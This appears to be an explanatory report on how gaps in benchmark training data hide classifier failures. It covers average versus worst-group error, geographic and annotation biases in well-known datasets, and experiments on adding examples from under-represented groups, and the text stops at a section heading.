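# Gaps in benchmark training data and the classifier failures they cause

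## What a coverage gap is and why test scores hide it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. A spam filter, for example, sorts emails into spam and the rest. Other classifiers sort chest X-rays by whether they show disease, or messages to a chatbot by whether the sender is trying to misuse it. Programmers usually train a classifier on examples instead of writing the sorting rule themselves. They collect a training set, which is a set of examples that each come with the right answer (the label) supplied by someone. Then they run an algorithm that adjusts the classifier until its outputs match most of the labels.

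A classifier could match its training set just by memorising it, so developers keep some labelled examples out of training, called the test set, and count the classifier's mistakes on those. Ideally the test set would be freshly collected, but collecting data is slow and expensive. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, write that practitioners instead commonly split one dataset in two, train on one part and test on the other. A public benchmark is a dataset published with a fixed split, so that anyone can train on the same examples and compare scores on the same test. Much of the field's work relies on a few benchmarks. According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, more than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs, trucks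 and ships.

Training and test sets split from the same collection lack the same things. If every photograph in the collection was taken by day, a test set made from a random tenth of them contains only daylight images, and a classifier that fails on night images can still get a perfect score.

The history of MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, is an example. Barocas and colleagues recount that in the original government data, the training digits came from two thousand Census Bureau employees and the test digits from five hundred high-school students. A test score therefore measured how well a classifier trained only on adults' handwriting could read teenagers'. MNIST's creators then mixed the two groups' digits and split them again into training and test sets. This allowed a cleaner comparison between methods, but the scores no longer measured how well a classifier could read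 handwriting from a group missing from its training data, because both sets now contained both groups.

Gaps can also be much harder to see than a missing group of writers. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, repeat an example from SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. In both the training set and the test set, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in examples where the second sentence follows from the first. A classifier can therefore learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in this data but not across the whole task, without lowering its test score.

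### Thin regimes and absent ones

A regime is a recognisable kind of input within a task, such as night photographs, long documents, or patients from one hospital. (It is also called a "domain", "group" or "subpopulation" in the literature.) The regimes that make up most of the training dataset are the typical cases. A coverage gap is a regime that belongs to the task but has few or no examples in the training dataset. Oil paintings are not a coverage gap for a chest X-ray classifier, because they are not part of its task. Whether children's X-rays are part of the task depends on where the hospital means to use the classifier, which cannot be determined from the dataset.

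Having few training examples of a group is a different problem from having none. In Waterbirds, a widely used dataset of bird images with land and water backgrounds, the smallest group has 56 of the 4,795 training images. In NICO++, another image dataset, the smallest group has none. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), who report both figures in *Change is Hard*, treat the two situations as separate types of shift and judge the absent case harder.

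A regime can be thin even when the sampling is sound. Suresh and Guttag (2019) point out in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that a group forming 5% of the population will form about 5% of a representative sample, which may still be too little to learn from. By contrast, if a regime makes up 2% of all inputs, the chance that 1,000 random draws miss it entirely is about two in a billion, so if it is absent, the collection process probably excluded it.

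A developer can check a thin regime by picking its few examples out of the test set and looking at the errors, but an absent regime has no examples to pick out. *Stranger Things* (2026) shows this limit in COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, in a study of objects that appear without their usual neighbours. The researchers used five thresholds to divide the validation photographs (a portion set aside for checking models during development) into typical and atypical scenes. Accuracy was lower on the atypical scenes at every threshold, by 4.5 to 6.5 points on average depending on how they had trained the model. But no threshold could isolate scenes in which an object and its usual neighbours never occur together, because the natural photographs could not supply them, so the researchers had to render artificial scenes.

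No sharp line separates the two cases. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic shifts, mentions regimes that are present in training "but at a very low frequency" and so fit neither case cleanly.

### The average is a weighted sum

Koh and colleagues describe data as a mixture, and the same notation shows why a test score can look healthy over a gap. Number the regimes $1, \dots, R$. Let $P_r$ be the distribution of examples within regime $r$, and let $q_r$ be that regime's share of the data, with the shares adding up to 1. The whole dataset then has the distribution

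$$P = \sum_{r=1}^{R} q_r P_r.$$

If the classifier gets a fraction $e_r$ of the examples in regime $r$ wrong, its average error is

$$E = \sum_{r=1}^{R} q_r e_r,$$

that is, each regime's share times its error, added up. A regime with a small share can have a terrible error rate and hardly move the total.

A classifier might be tested on data in which 98% of cases are typical and 2% come from a rare regime. It gets 2% of the typical cases wrong and 45% of the rare ones, which is not much better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. Its average error is $0.98 \times 0.02 + 0.02 \times 0.45 = 0.0286$, or 2.86%, which most people would consider good. If the same classifier is then used where the rare regime makes up 30% of the inputs, its average error rises to $0.70 \times 0.02 + 0.30 \times 0.45 = 0.149$, or 14.9%, even though its error in each regime is unchanged. If the test set had contained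 no rare cases, the reported error would have been 2%, and the 45% error would not have been measured.

It gets worse when people use the score to choose between classifiers. Suppose a competitor, B, halves the error on typical cases and pays for it in the rare regime:

| Classifier | Error, typical cases | Error, rare regime | Average error with 2% rare | Average error with 30% rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
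| A | 2% | 45% | 2.86% | 14.9% |
| B | 1% | 60% | 2.18% | 18.7% |

B wins on the benchmark and loses in use. The order flips as soon as the rare regime's share passes 6.25%.

Measuring error on the rare regime separately helps, but the estimate is imprecise. A test set of 1,000 examples would contain about 20 from that regime. An observed error rate of 45% on 20 examples has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 67%.

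The best-known real case is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial systems that classify gender from a photograph, using a new set of images balanced by gender and skin type. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Two existing benchmarks, IJB-A and Adience, consisted of 79.6% and 86.2% lighter-skinned people, and Suresh and Guttag put the share of darker-skinned women at 4.4% and 7.4%. At those shares, a 34.7% error rate for darker-skinned women adds only about 1.5 or 2.6 points to the average error, which let the errors go unnoticed. Suresh and Guttag infer that the errors were probably caused by thin coverage in the companies' own training data.

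More generally, an accuracy figure describes a classifier together with a particular set of shares. Barocas and colleagues cite researchers who rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the most influential image benchmark, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model lost accuracy on the new sets, by about five years' worth of progress, but the ranking of the models held up well. The Max Planck Institute essay treats rankings as what benchmarks really provide, and mentions a deliberately different dataset, ImageNot, on which the well-known image models came out in the same order. This is only partly reassuring, because each model was trained from scratch on ImageNot, so none had seen a regime that the others lacked.

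A test set can reveal a difference in coverage between models only if it contains the conditions where their coverage differs. In *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*, Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to turn day pictures into night ones for wildlife and driving test sets that had few night scenes. Adding these pictures made the test sets better at distinguishing models trained on night images from models trained without them.

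### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is used on. The mixture is a convenient way to describe exactly what has changed.

In a *subpopulation shift*, the regimes stay the same and only their shares $q_r$ change, as in the move from 2% to 30% above. Koh and colleagues use the term only when all the regimes appear in training, and use "domain generalization" when the regimes in use are entirely new. Yang and colleagues use "subpopulation shift" for both cases. The wider sense is more useful here because it treats an absent regime as one with a training share of zero.

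In a *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes while the relation between an input and its label stays the same. A subpopulation shift is also a covariate shift whenever the input itself reveals its regime. For example, adding night photographs changes the mix of images but not the correct label for any one of them. The relation can change when the input doesn't reveal its regime. Suppose a city hospital and a screening clinic produce X-rays that look alike, but disease is common at the hospital and rare at the clinic. If the clinic's share of the X-rays grows, the same ambiguous shadow becomes less likely to mean disease, so the relation between input and label changes too.

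In a *label shift*, the proportions of the labels change but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. For example, more patients have flu during an outbreak, but its symptoms don't change. A label shift is a subpopulation shift with one regime for each label.

None of these covers concept shift, where the right answer itself changes, for instance when a company redefines what counts as spam. Concept shift is a different problem from a coverage gap, and old examples with old labels make it worse.

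### Measures and detectors

Because the average depends on shares that a developer may not know in advance, researchers also report the worst-regime error, $\max_r e_r$, which is the error rate in the classifier's worst regime. Papers usually give its complement, worst-group accuracy. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so the worst-regime error is also the highest average error that any change of shares could produce. In the two-regime example it is 45%. For one classifier of land use from satellite images, Koh and colleagues report an accuracy of 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, so the worst-region error is 67.2%. The measure covers only regimes that someone has thought to list and has labelled examples for.

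Many classifiers output a score, and a developer chooses a cut-off above which the classifier reports a positive. The false positive rate is the share of negatives that score above the cut-off. AUROC measures ranking without using a cut-off. It is the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Like average error, AUROC hides failures in rare regimes. If a classifier guesses in a regime holding 2% of the positives and ranks all other positives perfectly, its AUROC is still $0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.99$.

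Two ways of building classifiers on top of large existing models recur in this report. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a further dataset, usually a smaller one made for the task. A probe is a small classifier that leaves the large model unchanged and learns to predict a label from its internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing an input. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) describes probes as increasingly common monitors for deployed language models, since they take almost no compute to run and can learn from tens to hundreds of labelled examples.

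Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much ordinary test scores overstate such a probe's performance. The task was to detect malicious prompts, including harmful requests, attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, and instructions hidden in documents. The data contained about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. A probe on the language model Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.997 on test examples from the same datasets as its training examples. Fomin then retrained it repeatedly, each time leaving out one dataset and testing on it, and the pooled AUROC fell to 0.912. This means the share of malicious–benign pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from about one in 330 to about one in 11.

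The damage varied widely between datasets. Accuracy dropped from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset, jayavibhav, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another, safeguard. The two accuracies for each dataset come from somewhat different samples, so small differences mean little. A missing source does not always cause failure, and the score on the ordinary test set did not show where it would. When a classifier fails in a coverage gap, the cause may be too few examples, a wrong rule or a misplaced cut-off.

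## How public datasets come to leave out parts of a task

The people who build a public dataset choose where to get the items, how to search for them, which categories to sort them into, whom to pay for labels, and what to throw away. Any of these choices can leave out part of the task, usually unintentionally, and later steps seldom restore it.

### Where the items come from

TIMIT, one of the oldest benchmarks in speech recognition, consists of recordings of 630 people reading sentences aloud. Barocas and colleagues report that most of the speakers worked for Texas Instruments, which helped create the dataset. All the speakers were native speakers of American English, 70% were men and 92% were white. A company's own staff are easy to record, but they are a narrow sample of the people who use speech recognition.

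Image datasets mostly come from the internet, which is a large source but supplies far more pictures from some countries than from others. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) used web addresses and accompanying text to estimate where the pictures in two popular datasets, Open Images and ImageNet, came from. They could place about two million of the nine million pictures in Open Images, and a smaller share of ImageNet. Of the Open Images pictures they placed, more than 32% came from the United States, and 60% came from six countries in North America and Europe. About 45% of the ImageNet pictures they placed came from the United States. In each dataset, China and India, then the two most populous countries, supplied 1% and about 2% of the placed pictures.

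To see how this affected classifiers, the researchers asked workers in Hyderabad, India, to find online pictures that matched certain labels and showed a community the workers belonged to. A classifier trained on ImageNet often labelled the Indian bridegrooms "chain mail", a kind of armour. Another classifier, trained on Open Images, was confident about American grooms and much less consistent about grooms from Ethiopia and Pakistan. The researchers did not test the obvious explanation, thin coverage, by adding Indian weddings to the training data and checking whether the errors went away. Oddly, when they mapped which parts of the misread pictures the classifier relied on, the maps highlighted the face and not the clothes.

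Newer collections are far larger but still geographically lopsided. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find place names in captions for twenty everyday things, such as houses, roads and flags, from three large English-language collections (Re-LAION, DataComp and CC12M). The United States, Britain and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the captions that named a place, Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. More than half of all captions named no place, so the true shares could differ. In Spanish captions, though, South America's share was 26.4%, which suggests that much of the missing material is online and is lost when developers keep only English text.

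Recent models still do worse on pictures from poorer places. Researchers often measure this with Dollar Street, a set of household photographs from 63 countries that records each family's income. *SigLIP 2* (2025), which introduced a family of image-and-text models from Google DeepMind, reports accuracies of 50% to 55% on Dollar Street and a gap between income groups only slightly narrower than the previous version's. *STAMP* (2026) compared models on Dollar Street and found that the better ones improved for every income group but gained more on richer households. *AI Sees Your Location, But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World* (2025) tested how well models work out where a photograph was taken, and found that they were right 48.8% of the time for developed regions and 41.7% for less developed ones. *GeoBiaset* (2026) cites a separate benchmark with the same lean towards North America and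 Western Europe.

*GeoBS* (2025), however, found that large pretrained models for classifying satellite images had less geographic bias than models trained for a single task.

The newest models also have uneven results across languages. On *MInfoVisQA* (2026), a multilingual test of questions about information-rich images, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3 both average about 80.4%, but the gap between best and worst language is 7.8 points for Gemini and 20.3 for Kimi. In Telugu, Gemini scores 77.3% and Kimi 64.1%. Neither developer publishes its full training data, so outsiders can't check whether thin Telugu coverage explains the difference.

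### Search terms and category lists

ImageNet's creators took nouns from WordNet, an English lexical database, and entered each one into search engines and the photo site Flickr. They then paid online workers to confirm whether each result showed what the noun described. According to Barocas and colleagues, about 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part. These workers could reject pictures but not add ones the searches had missed, so the collection was still largely American.

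Search engines also return some kinds of image more often than others. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) noticed that nearly all the mugs in Google's image results had the handle on the right, and that searched-for objects were almost always in the centre of the picture. Results also vary with the language of the query. ImageNet's creators translated their queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. But in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) cite a 2019 study in which Hindi queries returned very different pictures from English ones for "wedding" and even for "spice".

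A dataset's list of categories can also leave out parts of a task. The version of ImageNet that most people use has 1,000 categories, including 118 breeds of dog and only three kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver). A classifier trained on it cannot output any category outside those 1,000.

In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) checked how well datasets cover less common household objects. They relabelled the photographs in Dollar Street, took the 100 objects that appeared least often, such as calabashes and earthen pots, and looked for them in the category lists of seven well-known datasets. ImageNet's list included 8 of the 100, COCO's included 2, and Open Images' list of nearly 20,000 categories included 61. Dollar Street's own list included only 5, although its photographs show all 100, because it files clay pots and cool boxes under "refrigerator".

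Nwatu and colleagues tested CLIP, an image-and-text model from 2021, by describing objects by function (for example, something that provides a place to sleep) instead of by name. This shrank the gap in how well CLIP recognised objects from richer and poorer households by a median of 6 percentage points. CLIP's training data had not changed, so part of the measured gap came from Western names for the objects rather than from CLIP's inability to recognise them.

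### What annotators do to save time

In some datasets, workers write the examples as well as label them. For SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs described earlier, each worker read a photo caption and wrote three sentences: one that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier to guess the label from the worker's sentence alone. This should be close to impossible without the caption, but the classifier was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. It was right about 53% of the time on MultiNLI, a later dataset built the same way from more varied texts.

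It could do this because the workers had found quick ways of writing each kind of sentence. They often made a sentence false by adding a negation or by saying that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Many of the original photographs show dogs, which probably explains why "cat" is such a strong sign of a false sentence. To write a sentence that might be true, they added a purpose, which made it longer. To write a true one, they replaced details with general words like "animal" and "outdoors". The workers may have picked up some of this from their instructions, where the sample caption was about two dogs running through a field and the sample true sentence was "There are animals outdoors."

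Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into examples their classifier got right without seeing the captions and examples it got wrong. The best of three leading models of the time scored 93.4% on the first group, 72.7% on the second, and 86.5% overall. SNLI lacked enough true sentences with negations, false ones about animals outdoors, and so on. Deleting the easy examples isn't a straightforward fix. If a developer removes every false sentence containing "no", the word becomes a clue that a sentence belongs to one of the other two classes.

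Later datasets tried other ways of writing examples. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), workers had to write sentences that fooled an existing model, and classifiers that saw only those sentences did poorly. Using language models instead of workers was less successful. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B write sentences for SNLI captions, and classifiers that never saw the captions reached 86% to 96% accuracy. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) trained such a classifier on the human-written sentences. It scored 72% on other human-written sentences but 88% on GPT-4's, so GPT-4's sentences contained many of the same clues as the crowd workers' sentences, and contained them more consistently.

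### Leaving out awkward items and merging what is left

Dataset creators sometimes leave out material they had already collected or considered. TIMIT's creators recorded a few speakers with foreign accents or with speech or hearing abnormalities but left those recordings off the published disc, Barocas and colleagues note. For GLUE, a well-known set of language-understanding tests, the creators asked colleagues for ideas and received 30 proposals. According to Raji and colleagues, GLUE's creators eliminated candidates mainly for practical reasons, such as licensing problems, complicated formats, or scores that already left little room for improvement. The remaining tasks, Raji and colleagues add, don't systematically cover the skills that understanding requires, including the proper handling of negation.

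Merging existing datasets can fill some gaps, since each may have what the others lack, but the merged set still lacks whatever is missing from all of them. Fitting one dataset into another's categories can also create new gaps by leaving some categories with few examples. In *SELECT*, Feuer, Xu and colleagues (2024) rebuilt ImageNet's training set in five different ways, one of which was to take pictures from Open Images and map their labels onto ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Although human workers had checked those labels, the result did worse on most measures than a smaller set gathered by automatic image search. Feuer and colleagues attribute this to very uneven numbers of pictures per category. Merging can also let a classifier use an image's source as a clue to its label, for instance when one of several mammogram collections contains only cancers.

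### Guessing the dataset from the picture

If datasets differ in the kinds of pictures they contain, a classifier should be able to tell which one a picture came from. Torralba and Efros tested this on 12 image datasets that were popular in 2011. They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 pictures from each and used it to identify the source of new ones. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing, and was still improving as they added training data. Some datasets were easy to tell apart because they contained mostly city scenes or mostly single objects. They then repeated the test with only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, and the classifier was still right 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Cars in Caltech-101 tended to be shown from the side, for example, and ImageNet had a lot of racing cars.

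They also measured how much these habits reduce the performance of classifiers that decide whether a picture contains a car. The table below gives the classifiers' average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks pictures with cars above pictures without them.

| Trained on | Score on its own test set | Average score on the other five | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 | 30% |
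| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 | 28% |
| PASCAL | 35.2 | 32.6 | 7% |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 | 40% |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 | 61% |
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 | 73% |
| Average | 53.4 | 27.5 | 48% |

The classifier with a nearly perfect score on its own dataset had the largest drop on the others. These drops only partly reflect regimes missing from the training data, because the test sets also differ in difficulty. When the task was to find people, the classifiers trained on PASCAL and ImageNet did better on the other datasets than on their own because Caltech-101 and MSRC contain some very easy pictures.

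The datasets' negative examples, the pictures without cars, had gaps too. Torralba and Efros tested car detectors, each trained on one dataset, with negatives drawn from all six. Scores fell by 16% to 20% for detectors trained on SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL, presumably because the other datasets' negatives included car-like things missing from their training data. The score did not fall for ImageNet, whose negatives were more varied.

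The problem persisted as datasets grew from thousands of pictures to billions. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the naming experiment with three much larger collections: YFCC (photos from Flickr), CC (captioned pictures from around the internet) and DataComp (pictures from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages). A neural network trained on a million pictures from each correctly named the source of 84.7% of new pictures, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty volunteers with machine learning backgrounds averaged 45.4%, though they could browse the labelled training pictures without a time limit.

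Liu and He ruled out some trivial explanations. The network might have recognised traces of image compression, but its accuracy was still 68.4% after they shrank every picture to 32 by 32 pixels. It might have memorised its training pictures, but when they divided YFCC at random into three fake datasets, its accuracy on new pictures stayed at chance. It had evidently learned something general about how the collections differ. Exactly what it learned is still largely unclear, though the volunteers mentioned people and scenery in YFCC, and products on white backgrounds in DataComp.

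The source of the pictures seems to matter a lot. Liu and He tried all 20 combinations of three datasets from a pool of six, and accuracy was above 80% in 16 of them. The other four are the only combinations that include both DataComp and LAION, which both come from Common Crawl.

The experiment shows that the datasets differ, but not that any of them has a coverage gap, since two datasets might contain all the same regimes in different proportions. It also can't reveal a gap that the datasets share. Liu and He's network separates CC from DataComp quite well, yet Basu and colleagues found that the two collections have nearly the same geographic profile and that both contain little from Africa or South America.

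### Reuse as a field's standard

A gap in one dataset does more damage when many developers use that dataset. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, found that from 2015 to 2020 research on most tasks concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets. They measured this with the Gini index, which is 0 if papers use all the available datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. Koch (2023), in a summary also called *Reduced, Reused, and Recycled*, reports that the study covered 43,140 papers in 137 research communities. On average, researchers took their dataset from a different task 53% of the time, and datasets from just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use. In facial recognition, eight datasets accounted for 72.3% of use. The trends were much weaker in language processing. Reuse is also heavy in the small field of learning analytics,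 where *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) found that 116 of the 172 datasets in its sample had come from earlier publications.

One reason is that a good labelled dataset can cost millions of dollars. Another is social pressure. In an interview for AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Koch explains that a researcher may know of a dataset that suits the task better but still have to use the famous one, because the paper would otherwise lack legitimacy.

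A dataset that suits its original purpose can have gaps when it is borrowed for another. Shankar and colleagues say that ImageNet and Open Images were built for specific purposes and that problems may arise only when people adopt them for others. For example, a shortage of Indian wedding pictures hardly matters in a contest between algorithms, but it matters when someone uses the dataset to train a product for India. Koch says that the study measured concentration and borrowing, and that the harms are possible consequences, not findings.

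### Which omissions matter

Raji and colleagues agree that no dataset can cover everything. They compare general benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that supposedly holds everything in the whole wide world. Rather than broaden these benchmarks, they prefer to have benchmarks for specific, well-defined tasks.

A gap in a dataset is not always a problem. When the workers in Hyderabad looked for pictures from their own communities, they had trouble with labels such as "infielder", a baseball position. A dataset without Indian infielders is no worse for sorting pictures in Hyderabad, because hardly anyone there will submit a picture of one.

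The notation from the previous section makes this more exact. Let $q_r$ now be a regime's share of the inputs in use, $e_r$ the classifier's error rate there, $e_r^*$ the error rate it would have had with enough training examples, and $c_r$ the cost of one error. The gap then adds an average cost per input of

$$q_r\,(e_r - e_r^*)\,c_r.$$

The gap is harmless if the missing cases never occur in use, if errors on them have no consequences, or if the classifier still classifies them correctly, as Fomin's probe nearly did on one of the datasets left out of its training.

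Benchmarks count every error equally, so it is easy to forget that some errors do more harm than others. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that 80% accuracy might be good enough for sorting irises, but that anyone planning to eat a mushroom would want 99% or more. Suppose an app judges 10,000 photographs of mushrooms, and 40 of them show a deadly species that was missing from its training data. The app calls 16 of those 40 edible, and a version trained on that species would have called 2 of them edible, so the gap causes 14 extra errors. If the app also gets 2% of the other photographs wrong, it makes another 199 errors, and the 14 barely affect its accuracy. But the 14 could kill people, so they are far worse than the 199 if most of those only lead someone to throw away an edible mushroom.

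## Why errors rise where training examples are few

The most basic cause of extra errors in a coverage gap is that a rare regime has very little influence on training.

Most training algorithms minimise average loss. A loss is a number that scores one prediction. It is near zero when the classifier confidently gives the right label and large when it confidently gives a wrong one. For $n$ training examples with inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, the algorithm looks for the classifier $f$ with the lowest

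$$L(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big).$$

If 100 of 10,000 training photographs show night scenes, they supply 1% of the terms in the average loss that training minimises. Suppose an adjustment to the classifier would cut the average loss on night photographs by 0.5, a big improvement, but raise it on daytime ones by 0.006. The overall average would change by $-0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.006 = +0.00094$, so training tends not to make the adjustment. The classifier's behaviour on night photographs therefore depends mostly on what reduces the loss on daytime ones.

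A large neural network can often avoid this trade-off because it has enough parameters (adjustable numbers) to label every training photograph correctly, whether it shows night or day. But 100 night photographs may be too few for the network to learn what night scenes have in common, so it can label all 100 correctly and still mislabel a new one.

### How error falls with more examples

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, propose a formula for the error in one regime, which they call a group:

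$$\text{error}_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g.$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples from group $g$, and $n$ is the total from all groups. The first term is error that only the group's own examples can reduce, and the second is error that examples from any group can reduce. The constants $\sigma_g^2$ and $\tau_g^2$ set the sizes of these terms, and the exponents $p$ and $q$ set how fast they shrink. The last term, $\delta_g$, is error that no amount of data removes.

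The two rates make sense in a simple case. Suppose a linear model predicts a quantity for two groups that share slopes but have different baselines. Data from both groups help estimate the slopes, but only a group's own data help estimate its baseline. Rolf and colleagues show that a group's squared error is then the noise variance times $1 + 1/n_g$ plus a term of order $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of input features.

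In this example, a training set has 9,900 common examples and 100 rare ones, and both groups have $\sigma_g^2 = 2$, $\tau_g^2 = 4$, $p = q = 0.5$ and $\delta_g = 0.02$. These values are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. The rare group's error is $2/\sqrt{100} + 4/\sqrt{10{,}000} + 0.02 = 0.26$, or 26%. The table compares two ways of adding 1,000 examples.

| Training set | Error, rare group | Error, common group | Average error if 1% of inputs are rare |
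|---|---|---|---|
| Original 10,000 | 26.0% | 8.01% | 8.19% |
| 1,000 more common examples | 25.8% | 7.73% | 7.91% |
| 1,000 more rare examples | 11.8% | 7.82% | 7.86% |

Adding the rare examples more than halves the rare group's error, while adding the common ones barely changes it. Adding the rare examples also gives the lower average error, even though only 1% of inputs are rare, because the common group already has so many examples that another thousand help little. Rolf and colleagues prove more generally that if groups differ only in how common they are, the training mix that minimises average error gives small groups at least their share of the population, and usually more. With the numbers above, the rare group's best share of the training set is about 4.5%.

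Real data fit the formula only roughly. When Rolf and colleagues fitted it to pictures of animals and vehicles, the second term was practically zero, so pictures of one group barely reduced errors on the other. For book reviews in two genres, both terms mattered. The exponent $p$ was about 0.5 for the animals and vehicles but 0.2 for skin photographs of patients aged 55 and over. Halving the first term takes four times as many examples from the group when $p$ is 0.5, and 32 times as many when it is 0.2.

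Rolf and colleagues warn that the fitted values are also unstable. They drew ten pilot samples of 5,000 book reviews and used each to calculate the best mix for a new training set of 40,000. The recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.002% to 82%. The formula is more useful for illustrating diminishing returns than for planning a dataset. It also assumes that extra data never hurt, although in the skin photographs, leaving out the largest source improved results on the others. The formula cannot estimate the error for a regime absent from the training data, because the first term grows without limit as $n_g$ approaches zero.

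### What happened when researchers added the missing group

Mousavi, Shahbazi and Asudeh (2023), in *Data Coverage for Detecting Representation Bias in Image Datasets*, trained a network to judge whether a person's eyes were open or closed, as a system for detecting drowsy drivers might. They used infrared eye images from 37 people and left out everyone wearing glasses, which gave them 26,480 training images. They repeated the experiment on ten such samples. The network's error rate averaged 8.5% overall but 19% for people with glasses.

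They then put back 20, 40, 60, 80 and finally 100 images with glasses for each of the two labels, retraining each time. The gap narrowed as they added images. Even the largest addition, 200 images, made up less than 1% of the training set, so the extra data alone can hardly explain the improvement. The result may overstate how well the method works, though, because the collection included only 37 people, and some of those in the added images may also have appeared in the test.

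A company whose system fails for one group has to decide whose data to collect next. Hong, Kohno and Morgenstern (2023), in *Evaluation of targeted dataset collection on racial equity in face recognition*, simulated this decision for systems that judge whether two photographs show the same person. They trained a model on people from one racial group, then added people in steps, either from the same group or from another, and measured AUROC separately for every group after each step. They repeated this with three datasets and three kinds of model.

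Adding people from any group improved the results for every group. Adding people from the group with the lowest initial AUROC helped that group most and narrowed the differences between groups, while adding people from the best-served group widened them. In BUPT, the largest of the three datasets, the best-served group was the one labelled Caucasian, and adding its members widened the differences even when the initial training set contained none of them. A group missing from the training data may therefore not be the one that most needs attention.

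With the invented numbers above, adding 1,000 common examples likewise lowers both groups' errors but slightly widens the gap between them, from 17.99 to 18.08 percentage points. The gap widens because the common group benefits from both terms of the formula, while the rare group benefits only from the second.

The datasets differed in which added data helped each group most. In VMER, adding people from a group was the best way to improve results for that group. In BUPT, adding people labelled African or Caucasian improved results for Asian and Indian faces more than adding Asian or Indian people did. The formula can't account for this because it treats examples from all other groups alike. Hong and colleagues suspected the cause was how much of each picture the face filled, but the pattern remained when they controlled for that. They also note that companies may train on far larger collections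 (Clearview AI's has 30 billion images), so the results may not apply to their systems.

### Groups whose share hardly matters

Leaving a group out of the training data sometimes lowers accuracy on that group only slightly. Mousavi and colleagues trained a gender classifier on 7,055 white faces, and its accuracy on Black people was only about one percentage point below its overall accuracy. Adding Black faces to the training data brought the difference close to zero.

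In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained models on a random part of a dataset, then fine-tuned them on sets of a fixed size in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. Their data included chest X-rays, skin photographs and online comments. The X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not the fine-tuning set included any. But the skin photograph model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the fine-tuning set included none from that source.

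Three common explanations did not consistently predict which groups would benefit from a larger share of the fine-tuning data: the group was rare in the initial training data, the model started out doing badly on it, or its labels were lopsided. For instance, patients with support devices made up less than 20% of the initial X-ray data, yet adding more of them in fine-tuning did not help.

The distance between two groups in the model's internal activations was a better predictor. If X-rays of old and young patients with the same diagnosis produce almost the same activations, a final layer trained on young patients will handle old ones equally well. Alloula and colleagues prove a version of this when only the last layer changes, but their evidence that separation causes the sensitivity is preliminary. Their models had also already been trained on a random sample containing every group, so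 a group with a 0% share was absent only from fine-tuning. A model could do worse on a group it has never been trained on.

How a developer divides the data into groups also matters. In *Balancing Representations by Identifying and Generating Under-represented Data*, Laitenberger, Kataoka and colleagues (2026) trained image models without labels on two versions of a 100-class dataset, one with classes of equal size and one dominated by a few classes. They then tested the models on seven other classification tasks and found that equal class sizes changed average accuracy by only 0.1 points. Next, they identified images from the lopsided version that fell in sparsely filled parts of the model's internal space and used an image generator to add variants of them. This raised the average by 11.1 points.

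Part of that gain may come from the larger training set and the extra training. But randomly choosing which images to vary, instead of choosing them from the sparse parts of the data, gave results 6.6 to 6.8 points lower, so where the new images went mattered a great deal. The sparse parts evidently did not match the classes, so counting examples per class would not have revealed them.

### Giving rare examples more weight

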